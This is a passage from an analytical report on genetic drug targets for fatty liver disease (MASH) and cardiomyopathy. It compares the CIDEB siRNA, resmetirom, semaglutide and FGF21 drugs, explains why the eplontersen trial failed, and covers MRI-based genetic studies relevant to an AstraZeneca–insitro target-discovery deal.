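*Beyond Fat* calls HSD17B13 the genetic target with the most consistent clinical support in this disease. So far, that support is mostly lower gene activity and better blood test results. The evidence for PNPLA3 was similar until AstraZeneca biopsied patients after a year of treatment.

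### Imitating a protective mutation in CIDEB

The most impressive recent result involves a third gene, CIDEB, whose protein is found on the fat droplets inside liver cells. Regeneron (2022) announced that people with certain rare mutations that disable the gene had a more than 50% lower risk of fatty liver disease and of the cirrhosis it causes. Regeneron and Alnylam had already developed an siRNA to imitate the mutations' effect.

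*Single Dose of CIDEB siRNA Normalizes Liver Fat in MASLD* (Taubel, 2026) reports a slightly smaller effect in a newer analysis of 1,243,365 people. Carriers had 22% less liver fat on MRI, and their odds of MASLD or MASH were 43% lower than those of non-carriers. Their odds of cirrhosis were also 43% lower, with a plausible range of 19% to 60%. Early estimates of genetic effects often shrink as more data come in, but this one has shrunk only slightly.

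Taubel, of the London research company Richmond Pharmacology, is a co-lead author of the first trial in people, which the New England Journal of Medicine published on 8 November 2026. The researchers enrolled 40 adults with a body mass index of 30 to 40 and at least 8.5% liver fat. They gave three quarters of them a single injection of 15, 60, 200 or 600 mg of the siRNA, and the rest a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had received the siRNA.

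Six weeks later, average liver fat had fallen by 49% to 72%, depending on the dose. With no further injections, the reduction reached 58% to 80% by week 36. Of the 29 treated people with results at that point, 27 had lost more than 30% of their liver fat. Liver fat returned to normal in 62%, which would be 18 of the 29.

The drug's effect was much larger than the 22% difference seen in people born with the mutations. Most carriers of rare mutations still have one working copy of the gene, whereas an siRNA acts on the messenger RNA from both copies, so the size of a variant's effect is a poor guide to a target's value.

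The effect was similar at all four doses, so the lowest, 15 mg, may be enough. But each dose group had only seven or eight people, too few to reveal a moderate difference between doses, and the researchers did not design the trial to test differences statistically. Taubel's article reports how far levels fell from the starting point in each dose group, but not how they changed on placebo. Placebo groups in liver trials often improve a little, but even in so few people, a change large enough to account for these falls would be extraordinary.

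Side effects were about as common with the drug (87%) as with placebo (90%), and most were mild or moderate. One person on the 200 mg dose developed dangerously high blood sugar. The researchers judged it unrelated to the drug, and Regeneron reported that the person was later diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. No treated participant had a large rise in liver enzymes. With only about 30 people treated, a side effect that occurs in one in ten patients would have about a 5% chance of not appearing in the trial.

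Mutations that liver cells acquire during life provide more ambiguous human evidence. In badly diseased livers, some groups of cells have lost CIDEB function through such mutations. *Beyond Fat* explains that losing the gene may help cells survive in a fatty, inflamed liver, which would support silencing it. But the mutations could also be harmless by-products of the disease or an early step toward liver cancer, and existing studies can't settle which explanation is right. People born with CIDEB mutations have a lower rate of cirrhosis, which is reassuring, but their rate of liver cancer would be a more direct test of whether losing the gene promotes cancer.

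### Liver fat and scarring

The CIDEB trial can't show whether the drug reduces fibrosis. It used MRI to measure fat, and most participants had neither fibrosis nor raised liver enzymes when they joined, so they had no scarring for the drug to reverse. The trial's 36 weeks were also too short to show whether the drug prevents scarring, which develops over years.

Earlier research linked a 30% fall in liver fat with better biopsy results in MASH, and nearly everyone who received the siRNA exceeded that threshold. But the link may not apply equally to every drug. Weight-loss treatments, for example, also improve blood sugar and reduce inflammation elsewhere in the body. If those changes account for some of the improvement in biopsies, a drug that removes the same amount of liver fat without them would improve biopsy results less.

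The genetic evidence goes further than the trial, since people with CIDEB mutations have less cirrhosis as well as less liver fat. But they have had this benefit since birth. Having less liver fat throughout life may prevent scarring, while reducing it at age 55 may not reverse scarring that already exists. Regeneron's drug could therefore be good at preventing cirrhosis but do poorly in a one-year trial of patients who already have F3 fibrosis.

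A heart trial reported one day before the CIDEB results shows that a drug can strongly affect its target without helping patients. Pelacarsen is an antisense drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. A person's level is largely inherited, and high levels are associated with heart disease. In a Phase 3 trial of 8,322 patients with cardiovascular disease, pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events*). Yet major cardiovascular events were about as common with pelacarsen as with placebo (a hazard ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no difference). AstraZeneca's eplontersen had failed in much the same way in July.

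Regeneron is now testing the CIDEB siRNA in a Phase 2b trial in patients with MASH and F2 or F3 fibrosis. The main endpoint is still liver fat at week 26, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah. MASH resolution on biopsy at week 52 is a secondary endpoint. The trial could therefore succeed on its main endpoint while the drug's effect on fibrosis remains unknown for another six months. Regeneron says it is also recruiting for a Phase 3 trial, so it is committing money to the target before publishing any biopsy results.

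### How the genetic evidence differs between targets

The four genes have different kinds of support, and the companies have tested the drugs in different ways.

| Target | Evidence from people's genes | People in the most advanced completed trial | Main endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPLA3 (AZD2693) | A faulty protein increases risk | 220 carriers of 148M with MASH, F2–F3 | MASH resolution at 52 weeks | Dropped for lack of efficacy |
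| HSD17B13 (GSK's siRNA) | Losing the gene's function protects | 284 patients with MASH, F3–F4 | MASH resolution and fibrosis improvement at 52 weeks | Not yet published |
| CIDEB (Regeneron's siRNA) | Losing the gene's function protects | 40 people with obesity and fatty livers, mostly without fibrosis | First-in-human trial; liver fat followed for 36 weeks | Liver fat down 58–80% |
| IRS1 (CTRO-1013) | Damaging variants go with more liver fat | None | – | – |

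Silencing a gene has the best genetic support when people who lack a working copy are healthier, as with CIDEB and HSD17B13. Their health also gives some idea of a drug's long-term safety. The support for silencing PNPLA3 is less certain because doing so creates a state that differs from both the normal gene and the risk variant. IRS1 has the weakest support because variants that damage it are linked to worse health.

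The 2.6-fold advantage doesn't account for these differences. Minikel and colleagues had no data on direction of effect for most genes, so they would count a drug that silences IRS1 as genetically supported, just as they would one that silences CIDEB. The historical advantage that insitro cites may therefore not fully apply to CTRO-1013.

The choice of patients could matter just as much. A drug that targets the 148M protein can help only people who have it, which limits the market and requires a genetic test. CIDEB and HSD17B13 drugs should in principle work in anyone who makes the normal protein, which makes their trials easier to fill and avoids diluting the results with patients who lack the target. If AstraZeneca and insitro choose a target that matters only in some patients, they will have to decide which patients to include before Phase 2. FORTUNA's entry criteria may prove to have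 been too broad.

Regeneron's CIDEB siRNA has had good results on liver fat in people with early disease, while AZD2693 failed in patients with scarring, in a trial whose main endpoint was MASH resolution on biopsy. Because the trials differed in these ways, they don't show that CIDEB is a better target than PNPLA3. The CIDEB siRNA hasn't yet been tested in a trial like AZD2693's, but GSK's drug has, so its results may be the first indication of whether a protective mutation predicts success in established MASH.

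The more practical lesson for insitro is to look for protective mutations among its liver-fat signals. *Beyond Fat* lists two other genes with such mutations, MTARC1 and GPAM, for which companies had not begun MASLD trials as of May 2026. Chen and colleagues' search of predicted liver fat missed GPAM, so insitro's similar approach may also miss some of the best targets.

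## The MASH medicines a new drug would have to improve on

Until 2024, doctors had no approved medicine for MASH. The US now has two, and companies are testing many more in patients. Any liver drug from the AstraZeneca–insitro collaboration would have to compete with medicines that already reduce scarring in some patients, or work alongside them.

### Resmetirom and semaglutide

The FDA approved resmetirom, a daily pill from the US company Madrigal, in March 2024. It imitates thyroid hormone but acts mainly on THR-β, the main form of the hormone's receptor in the liver. In MASH this receptor works poorly, so liver cells burn less fat (Harrison 2024). Resmetirom is meant to restore the signal without overstimulating the heart, which relies more on the receptor's other form.

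Semaglutide, from Novo Nordisk, was already a widely used diabetes and obesity drug when the FDA approved it for MASH on 15 August 2025. Patients inject it weekly. It imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps the pancreas release insulin. Much of its benefit to the liver probably comes from weight loss and better blood sugar control. But in an analysis that researchers added after the *ESSENCE* trial, it also improved liver enzymes and markers of fibrosis in patients with a body mass index below 27 (Schattenberg, 2026).

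Madrigal's main trial, MAESTRO-NASH, enrolled mostly patients with F2 or F3 fibrosis, while Novo Nordisk's trial, ESSENCE, enrolled only patients at those stages. *Phase 3 Trial of Semaglutide in Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatohepatitis* (Sanyal, Newsome and colleagues, 2025) reported results for the first 800 of the 1,197 patients in ESSENCE. Both drugs beat placebo on both biopsy endpoints.

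| | Resmetirom 80 mg | Resmetirom 100 mg | Semaglutide 2.4 mg |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients on drug / placebo | 322 / 321 | 323 / 321 | 534 / 266 |
| Second biopsy | 52 weeks | 52 weeks | 72 weeks |
| MASH resolution, drug / placebo | 25.9% / 9.7% | 29.9% / 9.7% | 62.9% / 34.3% |
| Fibrosis improvement, drug / placebo | 24.2% / 14.2% | 25.9% / 14.2% | 36.8% / 22.4% |
| Patients treated for one more to improve in fibrosis | 10 | 9 | 7 |

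The last row comes from

number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (rate on the drug − rate on placebo)

For semaglutide, that is 1 ÷ 0.144, or about 7. Given the trial's margin of error, it could be anywhere from about 5 to 13, a range that includes both figures for resmetirom.

The trials differed too much to show whether semaglutide is the stronger drug, though it looks stronger in the table. ESSENCE patients had 20 more weeks of treatment before the second biopsy. MAESTRO-NASH counted MASH as resolved only if the patient's activity score also fell by at least two points. Its researchers counted patients with no second biopsy as failures, while the ESSENCE researchers estimated the missing results statistically. These differences may help explain why MASH resolved in 34% of placebo patients in ESSENCE and 10% in MAESTRO-NASH. The ranking on fibrosis improvement also depends on the measure used, because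 semaglutide has the larger difference from placebo but resmetirom has the larger ratio (1.8 against 1.6).

More than half of the patients whose fibrosis improved on either drug would probably have improved on placebo too. Some of them actually get better, perhaps because they eat differently once they join a trial. In others, the second biopsy may have sampled a less scarred part of the liver.

A trial can easily miss a drug's effect on scarring, as semaglutide's history shows. *Emerging role of GLP-1 mono, dual, and triple agonists* reports that in an earlier Phase 2 trial, MASH resolved in 59% of patients on the highest dose and 17% on placebo, but scarring improved in 43% and 33%, which was not a significant difference. Each group had about 80 patients. If the true rates were those later seen in ESSENCE, a trial of that size would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.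 AstraZeneca's FORTUNA trial of AZD2693 had groups of about the same size if it divided its patients equally.

Both drugs have benefits outside the liver. Resmetirom lowered LDL cholesterol by 14% to 16%, and patients on semaglutide lost an average of 10.5% of their weight, compared with 2.0% on placebo. Since heart disease kills far more people with MASLD than liver disease does, a new drug that helps only the liver would be at a disadvantage.

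### Drugs that imitate FGF21

The most promising drugs for scarring are long-lasting versions of FGF21, a hormone that helps control how the body uses sugar and fat. The genetic signals insitro found around FGF21 also support it as a drug target.

Efruxifermin has the longest biopsy record of these drugs. *Efruxifermin Shows Durable Antifibrotic Response in MASH Through 96 Weeks* (Brooks, 2026) describes two Phase 2b trials that compared weekly injections of 28 mg or 50 mg with placebo. One of them, HARMONY, had 126 patients with F2 or F3 fibrosis. At week 24, fibrosis had improved in 41% of those on 50 mg and 20% of those on placebo. By week 96, the figures were 75% and 24%.

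A rate of 75% is far above any rate in the Phase 3 trials of the approved drugs. But it covers only patients who had a biopsy at week 96, and 38 of the original 126 did not. If each group lost the same share of patients and none of the missing patients improved, the rate would be about 52%, which would still be very good.

The other trial, SYMMETRY, tested efruxifermin in 181 patients with cirrhosis whose livers still worked adequately, a stage called compensated cirrhosis. It missed its main endpoint at week 36. By week 96, among patients with biopsies, fibrosis had improved in 39% of those on the higher dose and 15% of those on placebo. Among everyone who joined the trial, the rates were 29% and 11%, so doctors would need to treat about six patients for one more to improve than on placebo. Efruxifermin is now in Phase 3 trials for both groups of patients.

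Efimosfermin, a rival drug, is injected only once a month. *Once-Monthly Efimosfermin Improves Fibrosis Markers in Phase 2 MASH Study* (Jennings, 2026) describes a 24-week trial of 84 patients with F2 or F3 fibrosis, in which scarring improved in 45.2% of those on the drug and 20.6% of those on placebo. Those percentages fit 14 of 31 patients with usable biopsies on the drug and 7 of 34 on placebo, so reading a few biopsies differently could have changed the result noticeably. New data from November 2026 cover 39 more patients, 15 of them with cirrhosis. Their livers became less stiff over 52 weeks, which suggests less scarring, but the researchers had no placebo group and reported no biopsies.

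GSK agreed in May 2025 to buy efimosfermin for $1.2 billion upfront and up to $800 million in milestones. The upfront payment is 30 times the one in the insitro deal, and it makes up 60% of the maximum, compared with 2.7% in the insitro deal. GSK was buying a finished molecule already in trials in patients, whereas AstraZeneca is paying insitro to look for targets. The price gives some idea of what AstraZeneca might save if insitro's work yields a comparable drug, though AstraZeneca would have to pay for the trials and for the programs that fail.

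In November, Abilov (2026) reported in *Pegozafermin Shows Cirrhosis Regression in Mice* that a third drug of this type, pegozafermin, reversed fibrosis in mice and showed signs of reversing cirrhosis. Mouse results like these are weaker evidence than the efruxifermin biopsies, but they are closer than a fall in blood markers to what insitro would need to show for CTRO-1013.

### Other drugs in mid-stage and late trials

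Several companies are developing drugs that activate the receptor for glucagon as well as the one for GLP-1. Glucagon makes the liver burn fat. Mazen Noureddin, a liver specialist who presented one of the trials, believes that it also acts directly against scarring.

Boehringer Ingelheim's survodutide is the furthest advanced. In a Phase 2 trial with 295 patients, MASH improved without fibrosis worsening in up to 83% of those on the drug and 18% of those on placebo, according to pharmaphorum's *Boehringer’s survodutide shows monster MASH potential*. Improvement is easier to achieve than the resolution measured in ESSENCE, so the 83% isn't comparable with semaglutide's 63%. A later trial, reported in 2026, found that survodutide reduced liver fat by 63% but did not use biopsies to test for an effect on MASH or fibrosis, according to BioPharm International (2026).

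Researchers presented results for three similar drugs at a liver conference in November 2026:

- **Efinopegdutide:** about half of patients on the 7 mg dose improved in fibrosis after a year, and the drug resolved MASH more often than placebo, according to Schattenberg (2026), in *Efinopegdutide Improves MASH Resolution, Fibrosis in Phase 2b Trial*.
- **Zabopegdutide:** it met both biopsy endpoints at 48 weeks, but in a trial of only 67 patients, according to Noureddin (2026), in *Zabopegdutide Improves Fibrosis, MASH Resolution at 48 Weeks*.
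- **Pemvidutide:** up to 42.9% of patients improved on tests of liver fat, inflammation and stiffness together, against 3.3% on placebo, as Jennings (2026), in *Pemvidutide Improves Multiple MASH Fibrosis Markers at 48 Weeks*, reports. These were scans and blood tests, not biopsies.

Another group of drugs activates PPARs, proteins that switch on genes for storing and burning fat. One such drug, saroglitazar, resolved MASH in 39.1% of patients, against 13.7% on placebo, but missed its fibrosis endpoint (Brooks, 2026, *Saroglitazar Resolves MASH Without Fibrosis Worsening*). A drug can therefore reduce liver inflammation without clearly reducing scarring within a year.

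Lanifibranor, a PPAR drug from the French company Inventiva, could be the next to be approved. Its Phase 3 trial has 1,009 patients, and the company plans to apply for approval in the first half of 2027 if the results are good, according to The Biotech Times' *Inventiva completes patient visits in NATiV3 MASH Phase 3 trial* (2026). On 23 November, Inventiva (2026) still expected the main results before the end of the year.

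### What the approved medicines leave untreated

Most patients' scarring doesn't improve within about the first year on the approved drugs. In the main trials, it didn't improve in 74% of patients on the higher dose of resmetirom and 63% of those on semaglutide. The efruxifermin results suggest that some patients may need longer. *Real-World Resmetirom Data Show Liver Stiffness Gains in MASH* (Brooks, 2026) reports Madrigal's data from outside trials, in which 37% to 55% of patients on resmetirom had at least a 25% fall in liver stiffness after about a year. The analyses covered only patients with two measurements, who may have been more likely than others to stay on treatment.

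People with cirrhosis are in the greatest danger and have no approved drug. In a Phase 2 trial in people with compensated cirrhosis, semaglutide did not beat placebo on MASH resolution or fibrosis, according to the review *Semaglutide in Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatohepatitis*. Efruxifermin's results are better, but they come from a trial that missed its main endpoint, and they still have to be confirmed in Phase 3.

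Researchers have also not yet shown that any of these drugs prevents deaths or liver transplants. *Evidence-Based Management of MASLD*, a review of drug treatments, does not rate the quality of the evidence for resmetirom. The reason is that the evidence depends on one main trial with a short follow-up and biopsy endpoints. For full approval, the FDA requires evidence that a drug reduces deaths, transplants or episodes of liver failure. MAESTRO-NASH is designed to test this after 54 months. In ESSENCE, patients stay on treatment for 240 weeks, and Novo Nordisk should have results on survival without cirrhosis in 2029, according to *The Role of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists*.

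These results matter to anyone choosing a new target because they will show how much a one-stage improvement helps patients. If every such improvement prevented a serious outcome, doctors would have to treat about seven patients with semaglutide to prevent one. If only one in five did, they would have to treat about 35.

Side effects leave limited room for a better drug. Diarrhea affected 27% to 33% of patients on resmetirom and 16% on placebo, but it typically lasted less than three weeks, according to *Resmetirom for MASH*. Kwo (2025) reports in *Semaglutide for the Treatment of Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatohepatitis* that 2.6% of patients in ESSENCE stopped semaglutide because of side effects, compared with 3.3% on placebo.

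The newer drugs look harder to tolerate. Side effects led 17% of patients with cirrhosis to stop the higher dose of efruxifermin, compared with 3% on placebo. The drug also slightly reduced bone density. In an obesity trial of survodutide, 19.0% of patients on the drug stopped taking it because of stomach and bowel problems, compared with 2.9% on placebo. A gene-silencing drug that patients inject a few times a year could have an advantage here if it proves safe.

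### Competing in the late 2030s

On the hypothetical schedule used to value the milestones, a drug from the insitro deal would reach the market in 2038, twelve years after signing. By then, doctors should know whether semaglutide prevents cirrhosis, and semaglutide will probably be available as a cheaper generic. Boehringer Ingelheim's 1,800-patient trial of survodutide should finish in 2031, and its separate trial in cirrhosis in 2029, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). At least one FGF21 drug may also be on sale by 2038.

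Another drug that mainly lowers liver fat would then be hard to sell. Resmetirom already reduces it by 35% to 47%, and several of the experimental drugs appear to reduce it more. AstraZeneca would do better to nominate targets that affect scarring directly, or that matter in patients who don't respond to existing drugs. insitro's liver-fat data aren't ideal for finding these, because a gene that controls scarring may have little effect on fat.

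A new drug could also be added to an existing one. Kwo, a liver specialist who advises Novo Nordisk, argues for testing combinations because MASH has several causes. Many people with MASH already take GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or obesity, so companies may have to test new drugs alongside them.

That makes it harder to show a benefit. Suppose a new drug raises the share of patients whose fibrosis improves by 15 percentage points. If 14% improve without it, as on placebo in MAESTRO-NASH, a trial needs about 115 patients per group for an 80% chance of a significant result. If everyone also takes semaglutide and 37% improve without the new drug, the trial needs about 170 per group. If the two drugs' effects overlap, so that the new one adds only 10 points, it needs about 380. A target involved in a different part of the disease would therefore be cheaper to test and more useful to patients.

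AstraZeneca could combine such a drug with others it is developing. When it dropped AZD2693 in November 2025, it still had a GLP-1 drug in Phase 1 trials for MASH, Fierce Biotech reported. It was also waiting for results on AZD2389, which blocks FAP, an enzyme found on scar-forming cells. Together, these two drugs would address the metabolic causes of MASH and the scarring. A drug aimed at a target inside liver cells, such as a gene that makes them vulnerable to fat, could complement both. AstraZeneca could test that combination without negotiating with a competitor, but the GLP-1 drug and AZD2389 would first have to succeed in their own trials.

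## Cardiomyopathies and the failed eplontersen trial

Most patients in AstraZeneca's failed eplontersen trial were already taking an effective drug, the same difficulty that new MASH medicines will face.

Eplontersen is meant to treat only one form of cardiomyopathy, and the companies haven't said which forms they will study together. Wingrove and pharmaphorum both mention only "cardiomyopathies". The choice matters because some forms are caused by defects in the heart's own cells and others by problems elsewhere in the body.

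### What goes wrong in the muscle

Heart muscle cells contain sarcomeres, tiny units that shorten when filaments of the protein myosin pull on filaments of another protein, actin. In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the best-understood inherited gene variants make the sarcomeres pull too hard and relax poorly. The heart wall thickens, and the extra muscle can obstruct blood leaving the heart. Most of the known variants are in two genes: MYH7, which codes for a form of myosin, and MYBPC3, which codes for a protein that restrains myosin.

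In dilated cardiomyopathy, the heart muscle contracts too weakly and the chamber stretches. Researchers have linked more than 250 genes to this form, according to a summary of *Frameshift variants in C10orf71 cause dilated cardiomyopathy* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024), though the evidence for many of them is thin. The most common genetic cause is a mutation in TTN, the gene for titin, a giant protein that acts as a spring inside the sarcomere. Infections, alcohol and some cancer drugs can also cause the disease.

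The amyloid form starts with transthyretin, a protein that the liver releases into the blood as a cluster of four identical units. Sometimes the cluster falls apart, and the single units misfold and stick together in fibers called amyloid. The fibers collect between the heart muscle cells and stiffen the heart wall. Some patients inherit a variant that makes the cluster unstable, while in others the normal protein starts to misfold with age. The disease affects 300,000 to 500,000 people worldwide, according to AstraZeneca's *Update on CARDIO-TTRansform Phase III trial for Wainua (eplontersen)* (2026).

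Genetic tests find no clear cause in roughly half of patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and in more than half of those with dilated cardiomyopathy, though the share is lower among patients with affected relatives. Some of the unexplained cases may come from variants in genes that nobody has yet connected with the disease. Others may come from many common variants that each add a little risk, or from a cause that isn't genetic.

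Even a known variant does not reliably predict how ill its carrier will be. One member of a family may need a heart transplant at 30 while another with the same variant has a normal heart at 70. Age, sex, blood pressure, exercise and a person's other genes account for some of the difference. *Engineered Heart Tissues Facilitate Noncoding Variant Studies in Cardiomyopathy* (2026) notes that rare variants with strong effects often cause the disease, but that its severity varies and GWAS results suggest many common variants contribute. A drug company could look for a target among those other genes. If one of them protects some carriers, a drug that imitates its effect might protect the rest.

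### Treating the cause or the heart failure

Three approved medicines act on the cause of the amyloid form. Tafamidis and acoramidis are stabilizers, pills that hold the four units of transthyretin together. Vutrisiran, an siRNA from Alnylam, lowers the liver's production of the protein. US regulators approved it for this disease in March 2025, according to HCPLive's *CARDIO-TTRansform* (2026). For the hypertrophic form, mavacamten reduces the pull of myosin, which is close to the underlying cause in many patients.

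Most people with dilated cardiomyopathy receive only general heart-failure drugs. Beta blockers slow the heart. Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists block a hormone that makes the body retain salt and promotes scarring. SGLT2 inhibitors, originally diabetes drugs, make the kidneys excrete more sugar and salt. These drugs help many patients live longer, but none corrects a faulty titin gene. The need for a new drug target is therefore greatest in the dilated form.

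### The eplontersen trial

Doctors had good reason to expect eplontersen to work. The protein transthyretin accumulates in the heart, inherited variants in its gene cause the disease, and drugs that stabilize the protein had already helped patients. Eplontersen acts one step earlier by lowering the protein's production.

Fontana and Masri (2026) published the full results in the New England Journal of Medicine on 28 August. The trial had 1,432 patients at 130 sites in 20 countries. Their average age was 76, and nine in ten were men. About 85% had a normal transthyretin gene. Half received eplontersen injections every four weeks for 140 weeks, and half received a placebo. All could also take other treatments, and 57% were on a stabilizer when they joined.

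The main endpoint combined deaths from cardiovascular causes with cardiovascular events such as heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart failure. The researchers counted every event, so a patient who went to hospital three times counted three times. They expressed the result as

rate ratio = rate of events on eplontersen ÷ rate of events on placebo

with adjustments for how ill the patients were at the start. The adjustments made some difference. The raw counts per patient give a ratio of 0.97, but the eplontersen group included slightly more people with severe disease, and the adjusted ratio was 0.89.

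| Result at 140 weeks | Eplontersen | Placebo | Comparison (95% range) |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Patients with at least one event in the main endpoint | 29.4% | 32.2% | – |
| Deaths and events in the main endpoint | 381 | 392 | Rate ratio 0.89 (0.73–1.09) |
| Cardiovascular deaths in the main endpoint | 74 | 70 | – |
| Change in distance walked in six minutes | −27.5 m | −47.3 m | 19.7 m better (9.9–29.6) |
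| Change in quality-of-life score, out of 100 | −5.4 | −9.4 | 4.0 points better (2.0–6.0) |
| Deaths from any cause | 111 | 130 | Hazard ratio 0.77 (0.60–0.99) |

Transthyretin in the blood fell by an average of 70% in the eplontersen group. The reduction compared with placebo was larger, at 77%, probably because some placebo patients began taking a stabilizer, which raises transthyretin levels.

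A rate ratio of 0.89 could easily arise by chance if the drug had no effect, so the trial failed. Placebo patients had nearly as many cardiovascular events as the researchers had expected, 0.45 per patient rather than 0.476. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 20% reduction, and the range of 0.73 to 1.09 includes a reduction of that size. The drug may have a modest benefit that even this trial was too small to establish.

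The other results look better but are weaker evidence, because the trial's rules allowed the researchers to formally test them only if the main endpoint succeeded. Fewer patients died on eplontersen than on placebo, but almost all of the difference came from deaths that the researchers did not attribute to the heart or circulation (about 26 on eplontersen and 44 on placebo). A drug for heart amyloid would be expected to prevent mainly heart deaths, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation as the drug. The slower decline in walking distance is easier to connect with the drug.

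### Why vutrisiran succeeded

Alnylam's trial of vutrisiran, HELIOS-B, met its main endpoint with fewer than half as many patients as the eplontersen trial. AJMC's *Vutrisiran Effects Consistent With, Without Tafamidis in ATTR-CM* (2026) reports results for the 654 HELIOS-B patients by whether they were taking tafamidis at the start.

| Treatment at the start | Eplontersen, rate ratio (95% range) | Vutrisiran, rate ratio (95% range) |
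|---|---|---|
| No stabilizer | 0.71 (0.54–0.93) | 0.67 (0.49–0.93) |
| Stabilizer | 1.14 (0.85–1.53) | 0.79 (0.51–1.21) |

Patients who started without a stabilizer did about equally well on the two drugs. The results differ for patients who were already taking one, but both uncertainty ranges there include no effect. Alnylam's *New Data from ATTR and Hypertension Programs* (2026) describes vutrisiran's benefit as consistent in both groups. That is too confident, because HELIOS-B had only 259 patients on tafamidis, and its researchers said the trial was too small to establish a benefit in them. Pooling the two trials' results for patients on stabilizers gives a ratio of about 1.0, though this figure is rough, partly because HELIOS-B counted deaths from any cause.

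AstraZeneca attributes the failure to patients' use of stabilizers. Fierce Pharma's *ESC* quotes Mina Makar, who heads AstraZeneca's cardiovascular, renal and metabolism business, as saying that doctors had hoped a silencer would add to a stabilizer's benefit but "unfortunately, there isn't" any added benefit. This is biologically plausible, because if a stabilizer already prevents most of the misfolding, lowering the amount of protein won't prevent much more. In the placebo group, patients on stabilizers also had fewer events to prevent, at 0.42 per patient compared with 0.72 among those who started without one.

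The different mix of patients explains perhaps a third of the gap between the trials. If eplontersen had the effects in the table but only 40% of its patients had been on a stabilizer at the start, as in HELIOS-B, its overall rate ratio would have been about 0.83 instead of 0.89. The two vutrisiran results combine to about 0.71.

Makar also called the drug's effect as a monotherapy, meaning without a stabilizer, "very strong". But more than half of the group that AstraZeneca describes as monotherapy, 174 patients in each arm, began taking a stabilizer during the trial. The group's result therefore combines the benefit of starting eplontersen before a stabilizer with the benefit of taking it without one, and the published figures don't separate the two.

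The stage of the disease may matter more than stabilizer use. Doctors determine the stage from a blood marker of heart strain and a measure of kidney function. The rate ratio was 0.63 in the mildest stage, which included 63% of patients, and 1.20 and 1.16 in the two later stages. By a rough calculation from the published ranges, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 400 trials, compared with once in 50 for the gap between patients with and without stabilizers. Fontana and Masri compared seven such divisions of the patients, so finding one gap as large as the stabilizer gap by chance wouldn't be very surprising. However, they had chosen the stabilizer group for a formal test before the trial ended, which counts in favor of stabilizers as the explanation.

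An effect of disease stage would also make biological sense. Eplontersen slows the formation of new amyloid but doesn't remove existing deposits, so it may come too late for patients whose hearts already contain a lot of amyloid. Analysts at Jefferies noted that the trial's patients were sicker and more intensively treated than those in HELIOS-B, according to Fierce Pharma. The most useful missing result is for patients in the mildest stage who were already on a stabilizer. If eplontersen helped them, disease stage was probably the main reason for the failure; otherwise, the stabilizers probably were.

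Two other explanations are weaker. Vutrisiran may lower transthyretin more than eplontersen does, but Fontana and Masri warn that the trials used different laboratory tests, which makes the reductions hard to compare. General heart-failure drugs may also have reduced the benefit that eplontersen could add. About 43% of patients in the eplontersen trial took mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists and 19% took SGLT2 inhibitors. Use of such drugs was higher than in the earlier trials.

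Eplontersen probably did not harm patients on stabilizers, despite the ratio of 1.14 in that group. Almost as many people had an event on eplontersen (105) as on placebo (107). The excess came from repeat events, which a few very ill patients can produce.

### What the failure means for choosing targets

The eplontersen result is weak evidence against transthyretin as a target, especially because the drug appeared to help patients who weren't taking a stabilizer or who had early disease. It also doesn't show that stabilizing the protein works better than silencing its gene, because the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to one treatment or the other.

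The eplontersen trial shows that a target's value changes over time. It enrolled its first patients in March 2020, when the stabilizer tafamidis was the only approved treatment, and by the end more than 80% of patients had taken a stabilizer. Transthyretin was still the right protein to target, but another drug already provided much of the benefit. For AstraZeneca and insitro, this is an argument for choosing targets in pathways that no existing medicine affects. In amyloid cardiomyopathy, for example, a drug that removed existing deposits might help patients whom stabilizers and silencers can't.

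Transthyretin had stronger human evidence behind it than almost any new target is likely to have, and the eplontersen trial still failed. The failure isn't a test of insitro's approach, since doctors knew about transthyretin's role long before anyone used machine learning to find targets.

### Learning from heart scans and ECGs

The hypertrophic and dilated forms change the shape of the heart, which MRI can measure. Reading the scans by hand takes an expert a long time, so researchers train neural networks to trace the edges of the muscle and calculate its mass. They can then use this mass as the trait in a GWAS, much as insitro did with liver fat.

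Cardiologists at Mass General, a Boston hospital, and their colleagues did this for 43,230 people in the UK Biobank. They divided the mass of the main pumping chamber by body surface area, because larger people have larger hearts. They found 12 genetic variants associated with this adjusted mass, 11 of them new. *Clinical and Genetic Associations of Deep Learning-Derived Cardiac Magnetic Resonance-Based Left Ventricular Mass* reports that each standard deviation of extra mass was associated with about 2.6 times the risk of later developing either hypertrophic or dilated cardiomyopathy.

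Some of these people may already have had an early, undiagnosed cardiomyopathy when they were scanned, so the apparently strong link between the trait and the diseases may be overstated. The genetic evidence avoids this problem but is much weaker. A score combining the effects of mass-raising variants was associated with only a 12% higher risk of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in one group and 18% in another. High blood pressure also thickens the heart, so some of the variants may act through the blood vessels or kidneys, and a drug based on one of these variants would be another blood pressure drug.

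*Analysis of cardiac magnetic resonance imaging in 36,000 individuals yields genetic insights* (2020) used several measurements of one heart chamber and found 45 new loci in 36,041 people. The scans helped, since earlier GWAS comparing patients with healthy people had found few loci for dilated cardiomyopathy. insitro's smaller GWAS of MRI liver fat found only seven loci, but the two counts aren't strictly comparable because testing several measurements gives more chances to find a locus.

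These heart measurements come directly from MRI scans, so they are more trustworthy than liver fat estimated from blood tests, but they cover only people who have had an MRI. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through the skin, are far cheaper and more common. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's *Machine learning model finds genetic factors for heart disease* describes a model that learns from ECGs and MRI scans together. The model can generate a moving MRI picture of a heart from an ECG alone, and its developers also used what it had learned to look for genetic markers.

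Using ECGs in this way could greatly enlarge a study, but it would reintroduce the errors that affected the liver search. A variant that changes how electrical signals spread would alter the ECG, and the model's output might wrongly indicate a change in the heart muscle.

### Heart muscle grown from stem cells

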